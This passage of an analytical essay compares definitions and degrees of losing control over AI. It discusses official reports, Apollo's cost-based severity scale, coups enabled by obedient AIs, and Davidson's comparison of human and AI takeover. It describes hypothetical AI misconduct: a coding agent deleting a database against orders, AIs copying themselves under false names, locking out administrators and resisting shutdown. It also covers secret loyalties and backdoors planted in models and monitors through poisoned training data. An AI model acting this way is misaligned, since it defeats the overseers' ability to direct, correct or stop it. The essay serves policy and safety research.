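2. It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and then does it. A faulty gauge, a paralysed committee or a jammed valve can each break the loop.
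3. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. Pumps that cope with an ordinary summer may be too weak for a drought, or engineers may respond too slowly.
4. The parts of the system must have goals that fit the town's goal and each other's. A billing department that saves money by cutting off the hospital does not meet this requirement.

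An AI could undermine any of these without gaining power itself. If a malfunctioning AI sets off too many false alarms in the control room, the town may lose control of its water even though the AI controls nothing. Chin and colleagues therefore conclude that humans can lose control without AIs gaining it. They also think humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

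On their account, partial loss is quite ordinary. Control always belongs to someone and applies to goals at some level, so one group may lose it while another keeps it, and someone may lose it over a minor goal but keep it over a major one. The town might lose control of its water pressure for a day and still supply everyone with enough to drink. Chin and colleagues conclude that AIs far below superintelligence can cause losses of control, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

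This is a useful way to describe what a particular group of people has lost, but it makes the category so wide that it could include both a drought and an AI takeover. To pick out what most people fear from AI, one would still have to specify how important the lost goals are, how the AI contributed, and whether the people can recover.

### The deleted database

Suppose a software company gives a coding agent access to its computers and tells it not to change the live database that holds customers' records. The agent runs into an error, decides that the quickest solution is to rebuild the database, and deletes it. An engineer notices a few minutes later and withdraws the agent's access, and the agent stops.

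The EU's wording covers this failure. The company gave a clear instruction about something important and the agent did not follow it, so the company could not reliably direct it. The engineer could still shut the agent down, but the Code requires the loss of only one of the three abilities. If the agent ignores such instructions even occasionally, the company does not reliably direct it, though one might object that a single lapse does not show that people have lost an ability, or that the company never had reliable control and so could not lose it. The deletion is still not a systemic risk in the Code's sense, which would require harm on a much larger scale than the loss of one company's records.

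The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not count it as loss of control. The agent was outside the company's control for a few minutes at most, and one engineer regained control with a moment's work. The report explicitly separates loss of control from cases in which current AI systems behave in ways their developers or users did not want, which it discusses as reliability problems.

This verdict holds even if the company has no backup and the records are gone for good. The definition concerns whether people can regain control of the AI, not whether they can repair what it did. An AI could do permanent damage in a second and then obey every order to stop, while another could be impossible to remove from the internet without having done any damage.

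If the agent had copied itself to rented servers under a false name before deleting the database, withdrawing its access would have stopped only one copy. If nobody could find the others, or if removing them meant shutting down much of a cloud provider's business, the company would have lost control in the report's sense as well as the EU's.

Chin and colleagues' account gives a third description, in which the company lost control over the goal of keeping its customers' records. It may also have lost control over the higher goal of staying in business, depending on whether it can restore the records from backups, keep its customers and perhaps deal with any legal claims.

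### The verdicts on the four cases

Under the Safety Report's definition, people have not lost control of AIs that hold a fraction of the world's resources if they could easily take that fraction back. If nobody could take it back, people have lost control of those AIs, even if the fraction is a single island, because the definition requires only one or more systems and sets no minimum for how much of the world they must hold. The EU's wording applies as soon as people can no longer direct, modify or shut down the AIs, whether or not they might later win the island back.

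On this view, the doomsday cult's AI is out of control if nobody, including the cult, can stop it. This is the clearest disagreement with Carlsmith, who holds that the AI has not gone rogue. If the cult built its AI to ignore all later requests, the cult has done what the 2025 edition describes a single person doing. But if the cult's leader can still stop the AI, it is under someone's control, and the Safety Report would treat its attacks as malicious use.

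The AI general is under the dictator's control while it conquers the neighbouring country as ordered. After it refuses to give back the army, it is under nobody's control, and retaking an army from a hostile commander would almost certainly be extremely costly. The view agrees with Carlsmith about the refusal, but the EU's and the Safety Report's definitions differ about the period before it. Suppose the general would have refused to return the army at any time, but nobody had asked. Control seems already lost under the EU's definition, which concerns an ability, because the dictator could no longer shut the general down. The Safety Report's definition requires AIs to be operating outside anyone's control, which doesn't seem to fit a general that was still following orders. The same difficulty arises with the country that hands its courts and army to obedient AIs and cannot take them back.

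The AI that lies to a suspected terrorist is the easiest case for this view, although Carlsmith could not settle it. The developer can presumably discover the lie, rewrite the specification and retrain the AI, so it has not lost control, regardless of what whoever wrote the specification would have wanted. The lie is still worrying because it concerns the AI's own safety. If the AI mistook one of the developer's testers for a terrorist, the developer might keep believing something false about the AI and see no reason to retrain it.

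### The position of the victims

The best argument for this view starts with the people an AI harms. Suppose an AI has broken into a city's hospitals and is switching off equipment. Like the company whose servers are under attack, the staff gain little at that moment from learning what the designer intended, but a lot from learning whether anyone can call the AI off. If someone can, the city can pay, threaten or arrest that person, or give in to their demands. If nobody can, none of this will help, even if the designer is in custody and deeply regrets what happened. Unless the AI itself is willing to bargain, the city can only defend itself.

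This explains why a definition might treat the cult's AI and an accidental escape alike. It also explains why "anyone's control" is a reasonable phrase, because for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the person who can stop the AI is its designer, its operator or a thief. Uuk and colleagues instead define control from the developer's point of view. If a thief stole a model and retrained it to obey only him, the developer would have lost control under their definition, but the thief would be in control under the Safety Report's.

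But the phrase "outside of anyone's control" excludes AIs that one person controls, even when their victims cannot stop them. A tyrant might have police and soldiers who are all AIs, and be able to direct, modify or shut down any of them. A dissident in one of his prisons could not stop them, just as the hospital staff cannot stop the AI in their wards. She might in theory persuade the tyrant to release her, but if he no longer needs human soldiers, taxpayers or supporters, she has nothing to offer him. The argument from the victims' position therefore applies to her too, although the definition does not cover her complaint.

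Supporters of the definition can reply that a controlled AI may still be terrible. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 accepts that AI could cause catastrophes without any loss of control, for instance through malicious use. This answers the charge of complacency, but it doesn't explain why the dissident should regard her situation as a different kind of problem from the hospital's.

Chin and colleagues can describe the difference between her and the tyrant more easily, since they hold that one person may have control while another has lost it. By their definition, the tyrant is in control and his subjects are not. However, the same would be true if all his soldiers were human, so the definition shows that the country is a tyranny but not what AI has to do with it. One could also change the definition to require that whoever has control be entitled to it. The tyrant's AIs would then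 count as out of control, but the definition would need a theory of who is entitled to control an AI, and a developer, a court and an elected government might all claim to be.

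## The view that loss of control comes in degrees

The views described so far mostly sort events into losses of control and everything else. This puts an AI that holds one island in the same class as an AI that has killed everyone, as long as nobody can stop either. Some researchers prefer to ask how large a loss is. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, compare a chatbot that gets round one of its safety rules with a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world. They write that both are technically losses of control but need different methods of detection and different responses from governments.

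*The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by Apollo Research, gives the most detailed version of the idea that loss of control comes in degrees.

### From 130 works to twelve prices

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition of loss of control that officials could act on, but found none in general use. Definitions from other industries were little help. In car safety, losing control can mean that a car swerves off the driver's intended path, while in cybersecurity it can mean that someone has seen personal data without permission. So they turned to AI researchers' detailed explanations of how people might lose control. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters.

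1. The work had to contain a scenario. This could be a story about the events leading to an outcome, or a detailed argument for how an AI could bring it about.
2. The scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control: the EU's, the 2025 Safety Report's, the Singapore Consensus's, or a much broader one from a bill in the US Senate. Most of the works never used the phrase themselves. Forty scenarios passed.
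3. The outcome had to be specific enough for Stix and colleagues to estimate its cost in dollars. Twelve scenarios passed.

The cost is a proxy for severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI from doing more damage and stopping any harmful process it has already started. If an AI releases a virus, people may be able to switch off the AI within minutes, but the event is still persistent because the virus will go on spreading. Persistence doesn't include the difficulty of repairing the damage afterwards. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up.

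They argue that money is a reasonable proxy for both quantities. Wars, pandemics and hurricanes tend to cost more when they hurt more people more badly, and blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more when they last longer.

Stix and colleagues found an existing estimate of a similar event for half of the scenarios and made their own rough calculation for the other half. In one scenario, AIs that manage electricity grids impose longer and longer blackouts and eventually lock people out of the controls. They assumed that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the EU would go unmet for three months, and that each missing megawatt-hour would cost $10,000 to $15,000. The result ranged from roughly $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion and averaged about $2.26 trillion. For human extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate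 of $600 trillion based on a value of $50,000 per life.

### The three degrees

Stix and colleagues used these estimates to distinguish three degrees.

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily and cheaply.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control causes the greatest possible harm, permanently. Their main example is human extinction.

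Eight of the twelve scenarios are bounded losses, and the other four are strict losses that end in extinction. In one bounded loss, American industries adopt an AI that protects computer networks. The AI starts treating attempts to shut it down as attacks and locks out the administrators. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but copies of the AI survive in backups and recovery is slow. Nobody has a clear way to regain control when the trouble begins, but doing so turns out to be possible.

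None of the twelve is a deviation, such as a deleted database or an unauthorised purchase, and Stix and colleagues conclude from this that deviations are not losses of control. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they mostly chose works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that subject have little reason to describe a deleted database in detail. The result shows which outcomes worry these writers, but it doesn't settle where a definition of loss of control should begin.

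The boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which set thresholds for events of national importance. A cyberattack on data had to cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation, and Stix and colleagues adopted this figure. But the threshold for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million. If an AI that runs a dam opened the gates and caused a flood with $500 million of damage, it would be a deviation on Apollo's scale, even though the department would have called an ordinary flood with the same damage a national-level event.

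### Distances on the chart

Stix and colleagues plotted the scenarios on a chart with severity on one axis and persistence on the other. Both axes run from 0 to 100, with a cost of $1 at 0 and $550 trillion, roughly the cost of extinction, at 100. The formula for a position on either axis is

100 × log10(cost in dollars) ÷ log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The logarithm in the denominator is about 14.74. For the national threshold of $1.4 billion, the logarithm of the cost is about 9.15, and 100 × 9.15 ÷ 14.74 is about 62. For $30 billion, the logarithm is about 10.48, which gives about 71. Stix and colleagues give $30 billion as the lowest cost among the scenarios they plotted, although two estimates in their appendix are lower.

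The table below applies the formula to some of their estimates.

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of a US national-level event | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI copies itself and steals billions to bribe people | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| Blackouts in the United States and the EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
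| A conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| The network-protection AI paralyses the United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| A pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The scale is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. An increase from $1.4 billion to $14 billion therefore adds as many points as one from $55 trillion to $550 trillion, though the first is less than $13 billion and the second is $495 trillion. The middle of the axis, 50, corresponds to only about $23 million.

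A logarithmic axis makes the smaller losses visible. On an ordinary axis with $550 trillion at 100, the blackouts would sit at 0.4 and the theft would be indistinguishable from zero. But the logarithmic axis also makes very different catastrophes look similar. A pandemic that kills about a third of humanity sits about four points below one that kills everyone, which is less than the distance between the theft and a loss of $30 billion. The axis also makes the estimates look more certain than they are. The estimated cost of the network-protection scenario ranges from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, because Stix and colleagues scaled up the damage from two very different hurricanes to cover the whole United States. The higher figure is about twenty times the lower one, but they are only nine points apart on the chart.

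### One estimate for two axes

Stix and colleagues found it hard to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so they used the same estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal. If one AI shut down a country's stock exchange for a day and another added a tiny charge to every bank payment for twenty years, at the same total cost, both would appear at the same point. Yet the first harm would be severe but brief, and the second mild but lasting.

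Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence need not be equal. They think the two are close enough for the twelve scenarios, and their first question for future research concerns cases where the two differ. Uuk and colleagues nevertheless summarise a bounded loss as one with high severity and low persistence. No point on the chart has that combination, and the summary doesn't quite fit Apollo's definition either, under which a bounded loss is difficult to contain.

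The estimates also leave out much of the persistence they are supposed to measure. In the email scenario, a writing assistant gradually makes people anxious about communicating and quick to take offence, and years pass before everyone notices. Stix and colleagues assumed that an additional 1% of American adults would develop an anxiety disorder, but they counted only one year of the extra medical bills, so their estimate would be the same however much longer the problem lasted.

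In another scenario, humanity has to shut down a network of automated companies, which leads to decades of economic dislocation. Stix and colleagues put the cost at 15% of one year's world output today, or $16.7 trillion, based on the fall of about 15% in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression. They call this estimate extremely conservative. If output stayed 15% lower for twenty years, the cost would be about $334 trillion and the scenario would move from about 90 to about 99 on the scale, almost as far along as extinction.

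### Subjection, slow decline and AIs that do no damage

A strict loss has to be permanent and as severe as possible. Suppose AIs rule the world forever and keep eight billion people healthy and comfortable, but never let them decide anything important. This would be as permanent as extinction, because nobody could end it. But most people would be alive and most of the world's wealth would still exist, so the estimated damage might be quite small. Stix and colleagues at one point describe the upper boundary as humanity losing control of its future in an absolute sense, which fits this world well. However, they set the boundary at the damage extinction would cause, which this world might never reach.

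Two of the four strict scenarios, from Carlsmith's 2021 report and a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, show the same problem. Both works argue that AI may permanently disempower humanity. Dung defines this as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and says extinction is its most likely form. Carlsmith calls extinction one salient route to disempowerment. Stix and colleagues treated both scenarios as extinction in order to put a price on them. They list how to measure disempowerment without extinction as an open question.

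Stix and colleagues also exclude human disempowerment from their study because its outcome is too uncertain for their method. This leaves out gradual loss of control. A country whose officials no longer understand its AI-run financial system might grow richer every year, so its loss of control would cause no harm to plot. They accept, however, that loss of control can be "a creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when people lost control, particularly in advance. Bollinger and colleagues try to account for this by grading losses by timing as well as severity, so that they can include losses that build up through drift and dependence without any single event.

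In Apollo's framework, a society where nothing has gone wrong yet may still be in a "state of vulnerability", which means that an AI has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. The country that has handed its courts and army to obedient AIs seems to be in this state, and so does the dictator whose general would refuse to give back the army but hasn't been asked. If the AI is going to cause a loss later, Stix and colleagues call the loss "suspended", for example when an AI is accumulating resources but has not yet done anything harmful with them. They admit that people may be unable to tell whether a loss is suspended, or why.

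This helps with the general before his refusal, a case that is hard to classify under the official definitions. But it also means that if an AI is impossible to stop and no harm has followed, nobody has lost control of it in Apollo's sense. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues report the view that losing control of an AI is a harm in itself. On that view, a hospital whose staff can no longer switch off an AI has already been harmed, even if every patient is doing well.

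### Warning levels

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, also uses a scale, but it mostly measures how widely people have observed worrying behaviour. The idea comes from public warning systems such as the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels. The report's levels describe the overall danger at a given time, whereas Apollo's degrees describe a particular event.

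Tkeshelashvili and colleagues watch for seven behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only looked right during training, and gradual drift from intended behaviour. At level 0, nobody has seen any of them. At level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour. At level 3, incidents show a consistent pattern across different uses, or two of the behaviours appear together.

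Only levels 4 and 5 of the scale include harm. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control have broken down, attempts to correct the AI fail, and people suffer large-scale harm. The scale also has a threshold beyond which nobody can return the systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

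Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world had reached when they wrote. But they report that all seven behaviours had appeared in both experiments and real use, which would rule out levels 0 and 1 as they describe them.

Grading loss of control by how widespread a behaviour is can give odd results. One example from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is insecure code written by AI assistants. In an analysis of more than 7,700 files, about 12% contained security flaws, which they treat as a sign that the assistants have learned to finish the code without making it secure. Because the pattern is consistent across many users, it seems to meet a condition for level 3, though any of those users could close the program. But a single AI that quietly took control of a power station would be an isolated incident at level 2 until it did some damage.

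Bollinger and colleagues say that the warning levels follow a similar logic to Apollo's degrees, but this is true only near the top of the two scales. Lower down, Apollo's scale ranks rare but ruinous events higher, while the institute's ranks common but harmless ones higher. The institute's ranking is sensible for an early warning system, because officials want to hear about recurring dangerous behavior before it costs anyone billions of dollars.

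### Four meanings of "partial"

A loss of control can be partial in several ways, which a single scale tends to conflate. In the first test case, rogue AIs hold a fraction of the world's resources and humans keep the rest. The loss is partial in terms of resources, but whether it is partial in other ways depends on details the case doesn't include.

| Sense of "partial" | What makes a loss partial | The AIs with a fraction of the world |
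|---|---|---|
| Share of resources | The AIs hold some of the money, land, computers or weapons | Partial by description |
| Duration | The AIs' hold comes to an end | Partial only if they later lose the fraction |
| Reversibility | People could take back what the AIs hold | Partial if people could retake the fraction at a bearable cost |
| Number of systems | Some AIs have escaped and others still obey | Partial if most AIs still obey; total if all have gone rogue but gained no more than this |

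Duration and reversibility are easy to mix up. If AIs held an island for ten years only because nobody thought it worth sending a navy, the loss of control would be long but reversible. An AI might also control a country's missiles for just an hour before shutting itself down, with nobody able to take them back during that hour.

Chin and colleagues' discussion of partial loss is mainly about recovery. They want societies to be able to absorb such losses, with some means at every level of resetting goals and rebuilding whatever has failed. Whether losing a fraction of the world to AIs is partial in this sense depends as much on the humans as on the AIs. A country with twenty ports can lose one and send its ships to the other nineteen, but a country may starve if it loses its only port.

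To say how partial a loss of control is, we would need to know what the AIs could do with their share of resources as well as what it is worth. If the AIs took 1% of the world's wealth, and we priced the event at the value of what they took, it would cost almost $5 trillion and sit at about 86 on Apollo's chart. If they took half, it would sit at about 98. But the world's nuclear weapons, or the few factories that make the most advanced computer chips, are a tiny part of its wealth, and AIs that held either could threaten everyone else.

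### What a measure of size can do

Distinguishing degrees of loss of control is most useful to the people who have to respond. A hospital manager who hears that an AI is out of control needs to know whether to call the supplier or start moving patients. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes three classes of response, in proportion to the severity of the incident. A yes-or-no definition is a poor guide for these decisions. If it is broad enough to cover every chatbot that disobeys an instruction, Stix and colleagues worry that people will stop taking the phrase seriously. A definition limited to total loss of control leaves out most of what researchers describe in detail, since eight of the twelve scenarios fall in the middle.

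Distinguishing degrees of loss also shows which losses concern every country. Stix and colleagues point out that a strict loss could begin in one country and destroy all the others, so each country has a selfish reason to care how carefully its rivals handle AI. This is less clear for a bounded loss, which might stay within one country's borders.

However, a scale of this kind measures how bad an event was, not whether anyone intended it. Suppose the blackouts happen once because badly trained AIs pursue the wrong goal, and again because a hostile government has told the AIs to cut off the power. If the damage is the same, both events score 84, though they call for different remedies. Similarly, if the doomsday cult's AI succeeds, it scores 100, the same as an AI that turned on well-meaning designers.

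Someone who thinks loss of control comes in degrees can fairly reply that a measure of size doesn't have to explain causes. A flood is equally deep whether a dam burst or somebody blew it up. But size alone doesn't determine which events are losses of control, because a war between two human armies could also cost $5.5 trillion. We need another criterion to identify these events before we can grade them. Stix and colleagues used the four existing definitions, one of which, from the Senate bill, refers to what an AI's designers or operators intended.

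Their account of causes also involves intention. They hold that a loss of control is implausible unless an AI malfunctions, either through misalignment, in which its goals depart from what people intended, or through an ordinary failure. They allow that misuse might lead to either, but do not pursue the point. The cult's AI is hard to fit into this account. Even if everyone dies, it has not malfunctioned, because it works perfectly and has the goals its designers wanted.

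One could keep the degrees and add a separate label for intention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* does something like this by distinguishing adversarial from accidental losses, but it uses "adversarial" to mean that the AI is trying to undermine human control, whether or not a person wanted it to. Bollinger and colleagues deal with human intention by excluding malicious use from their study, on the grounds that the AI is then a tool and the person using it is the threat.

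Apollo's scale doesn't record who gained from an event, either. If a president used obedient AI soldiers to abolish elections overnight, without firing a shot or interrupting business, the immediate damage might be close to zero.

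## The view that illegitimate power matters more than who seeks it

Some researchers think one of the main dangers of advanced AI is that a person or an AI will gain overwhelming power illegitimately, and they care less about which of the two it is. They put a coup by people who command obedient AIs in the same class of danger as a takeover by AIs acting for themselves. The term "loss of control" doesn't fit the whole class, since the people behind a coup may control their AIs perfectly.

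### Coups that need few people

Seizing a country has always taken many people. A general who wants to overthrow the government needs officers to pass on his orders, soldiers to occupy the parliament and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and any of them can refuse or warn somebody. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AIs can do the work of the soldiers and officials, a handful of people, or even one person, could take over an established democracy without persuading anyone else to help.

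They describe three routes.

1. A head of state or a military commander replaces people with AIs that obey only him. The loyalty can be quite open, as with the president's soldiers.
2. Somebody who builds AIs gives them a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.
3. A few people in an AI company or a government have exclusive access to AIs that are far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking. They use these to build up power until nobody can stop them.

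Rose Hadshar later wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which covers more than coups. Her summary of it, *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, defines the risk as AI enabling a small group of humans to amass huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else. Automation helps such a group by giving it a large AI workforce and lowering the value of everyone else's labour. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a version in which elections continue. Voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, and are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people hear and believe.

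The oligarchs might never break a law, so someone who objects to them needs a broader idea of illegitimacy than illegality. The philosopher Adam Bales offers a possible one in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He says a person has power over others if he can get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. This is not always bad. A basketball coach has power over his players, but they consent to it and he uses it for their benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power over people "domination". He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without regard to them.

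By that standard, the oligarchs dominate everyone else even if they gained their position lawfully. AIs that lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth and political offices might also dominate everyone else, even though Carlsmith's definition doesn't count them as rogue.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is the hardest of the three routes to fit into the usual categories. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having one when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, the "principal", without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert one specific security flaw whenever it sees a certain password. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and use its own judgement about how to help its principal.

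Suppose the head of an AI company has its main model trained to favour him in this broad way. A ministry uses the model to draft regulations, and they come out slightly more favourable to him. A newspaper uses it to search documents and never sees the ones most damaging to him. The company's engineers use it to help train the next model, which inherits the loyalty.

If all these users found out, the AI would look to them as if it had gone rogue, because it misrepresents its motives, manipulates people and gains influence for a purpose they know nothing about. But by Carlsmith's definition it has not gone rogue, because one of its designers intended all this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not call it a loss of control either, as long as the head of the company can stop it. If illegitimate power is the main concern, the case is much easier to classify, because one man is gaining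 influence over a ministry and a newspaper that never agreed to it.

Researchers have already built models with narrow secret loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* summarises an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors who could test the models only from outside, with a realistic amount of access, failed to tell them apart from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure. Nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce the broad loyalty the head of the company would need, so the experiment is better evidence about detection than about how close such a coup is.

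Monitoring a model while it runs could limit it to subtle, low-stakes actions, but an attacker who can interfere with training could also corrupt the monitor. The same paper cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a program that screens a model's conversations. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that a chosen signal activates.

A real model has shown something similar, apparently by accident. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found it looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended behaviour that arose from the model's knowledge of where it came from. If so, it was not a secret loyalty under the definition above, which requires an intention. The shorter definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the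 abstract of the same research, doesn't mention intention and requires only that the model's behaviour advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure. Consulting Musk's opinions still falls short of advancing his interests, but users who wanted an independent answer had the same reason to complain whether or not anyone had planned the behaviour.

### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Another approach is to ask who is accountable, rather than whether the AI or a person is the villain. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts every harm that AI could do to a whole society into six types, using a series of yes-or-no questions about the AI's creators.

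| Type | When a harm belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is mainly accountable for creating the AI | Many firms' trading programs interact and set off a crash |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major effect on society | A company leaks the artificial hate speech it made for testing |
| 3. Worse than expected | They expected a major effect, but no substantial risk | An email assistant gradually makes its users distrustful |
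| 4. Wilful indifference | They anticipated harm but did not intend it | A company keeps a profitable system despite its employees' warnings |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | They intended harm and were not mainly acting for a state | A gang makes delivery drones carry explosives |
| 6. State weaponisation | They intended harm and were acting for a state | An army uses drones for mass killing |

The first type includes dangers that can arise without anyone intending harm. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, companies automate themselves to keep up with competitors until a network of them can run with no human input. The network eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Stix and colleagues drew on this story for the scenario in which they estimated the cost of decades of economic dislocation. Someone worried about coups might overlook the story because nobody seizes power in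 it, but the companies end up with power that no one can check.

People who neither intend harm nor take care to avoid it could fall under three of Critch and Russell's types. A developer that expects its AI to do serious harm and releases it anyway for profit shows wilful indifference. 80,000 Hours seems to mean such developers when it argues that people might create power-seeking AI systems without enough safeguards, despite the risks. But if a developer never considers what its AI might do, any harm counts as worse than expected, or as bigger than expected if the developer thought hardly anyone would use it. The developer then shares a category with one that tested its AI carefully for years and was unlucky. Critch and Russell ask what creators expected, not what they should have expected, so a developer that ignores the risks can end up in a category that sounds more innocent.

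Critch and Russell's story about indifference shows how this could happen. A company's automated testing system learns to win users by getting them to cause problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Worried employees bring in outside auditors, but the auditors can't prove anything because the system is too opaque, and no law requires it to be intelligible. Critch and Russell want companies to record how they affect users' well-being and to use interpretable AI, partly so that indifferent creators have fewer chances to "look the other way". These measures would make it harder for careless developers to claim they didn't know about the harm.

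The taxonomy also barely covers careless operators. If a bank buys an AI, ignores the manual and causes a financial crisis, the taxonomy's questions are still about what the AI's creators expected and intended. The first type includes the use of a technology as well as its creation, but only in cases where no one is uniquely accountable, and here the bank plainly is.

Coups fit the taxonomy badly too. Suppose the head of an AI company believes he will govern a country well and takes it over without hurting anyone. He intends no harm, so his coup does not count as weaponisation. If he succeeds, he will also claim to be the state. Critch and Russell's questions are about harm and accountability, and their scheme does not treat gaining power illegitimately as a harm in itself.

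### Would a human takeover be worse?

One can put human and AI takeovers in the same class without thinking them equally bad. But if one were much worse, it would make sense to accept some extra risk of the other to prevent it. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he describes as rough, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson starts with how people and AIs get their values. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors whenever these helped them survive and reproduce, and people still often gain by behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. He thinks the AIs of early 2025 were already more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

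But the average AI is the wrong one to consider, because an AI that takes over the world is unlikely to be average. Davidson illustrates the problem with a graph of two bell curves. AIs have better values than humans on average, but we are much less sure what an AI's values will be, so their curve is wider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score values out of 100. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, AIs average 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and only those who score below 30 would seize power. For a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the average score of those below a threshold *t* is

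*μ* − *σ* × *φ*(*a*) ÷ *Φ*(*a*), where *a* = (*t* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

Here *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and *Φ* is the share of its area to the left of *a*. The humans who seize power then score about 26 on average, and the AIs that do so score about 18, even though AIs as a whole are better on average.

Davidson then qualifies this picture, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends less on what they want for the distant future than on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate, obey the law and respect other people's freedom. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human correction, but they might still have succeeded in making it care about things that people value. Davidson therefore treats a takeover as strong evidence that the AI was uncooperative, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

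Selection also makes people who would seize a country for themselves more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some would be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI. Davidson adds that an AI clever enough to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human would, for example in handling threats. He concedes that a human who took an AI's advice could avoid the same mistakes, and that a dictator with nothing left to fear might behave better than he did while gaining power.

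Davidson also gives a serious reason to doubt his own conclusion. AI developers increasingly train their systems on tasks such as programming, using automatic scoring that rewards success regardless of kindness. An AI trained mostly this way might care about making progress every minute, or about never doing anything unnecessary, and might fill the future with activity that is worth almost nothing to people. Davidson expects some training in kindness to continue alongside this, so that such AIs would still create a good deal of value. But he does not know how much of that training would continue, and his preference for an AI takeover depends heavily on this guess.

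A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled that several people had discussed the question before and reached the opposite conclusion, that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. One reason, which Davidson acknowledges, is that we know roughly what people want. Most of them like happiness, games, love and friendship, and even a selfish ruler might allow a good deal of these. We have no comparable knowledge of the AIs that would take over. Davidson shows that this ranking is less obvious than it looks, but does not show that it is wrong.

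### Who loses the control

Bales distinguishes domination from two other kinds of disempowerment: incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build decent lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a whole loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. A human tyrant with AI police dominates his subjects and may incapacitate many of them, but he does not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because one human still decides where civilisation goes. If his AIs overthrew him and ignored everyone's wishes, humanity would be disenfranchised, though the change might make little difference to a prisoner in one of his jails.

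This supports the idea that human and AI takeovers share something important, but also shows what an AI takeover could add. Bales himself sets human seizures of power aside as a different route to disempowerment.

In a footnote, he remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from a loss of democratic human control. The definitions based on regaining control treat the two alike, since in both cases humans can no longer stop the AIs. If legitimacy matters, the cases are clearly different, because AIs that take power from an elected government take something the people had a right to. The dictator should never have had his power, and his subjects lose much less when AIs take it from him. They might even gain, if the AIs then gave the country free elections.

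### The cult, the general and the island

This view differs most from the other three in the case of the AI general. For Carlsmith and under the official definitions, the main concern is the general's refusal to return the army. But if illegitimate power matters most, the main wrong is the invasion, which the general carried out obediently. The refusal only transfers the army from one illegitimate holder to another, and it could make things better or worse depending on what the general does next.

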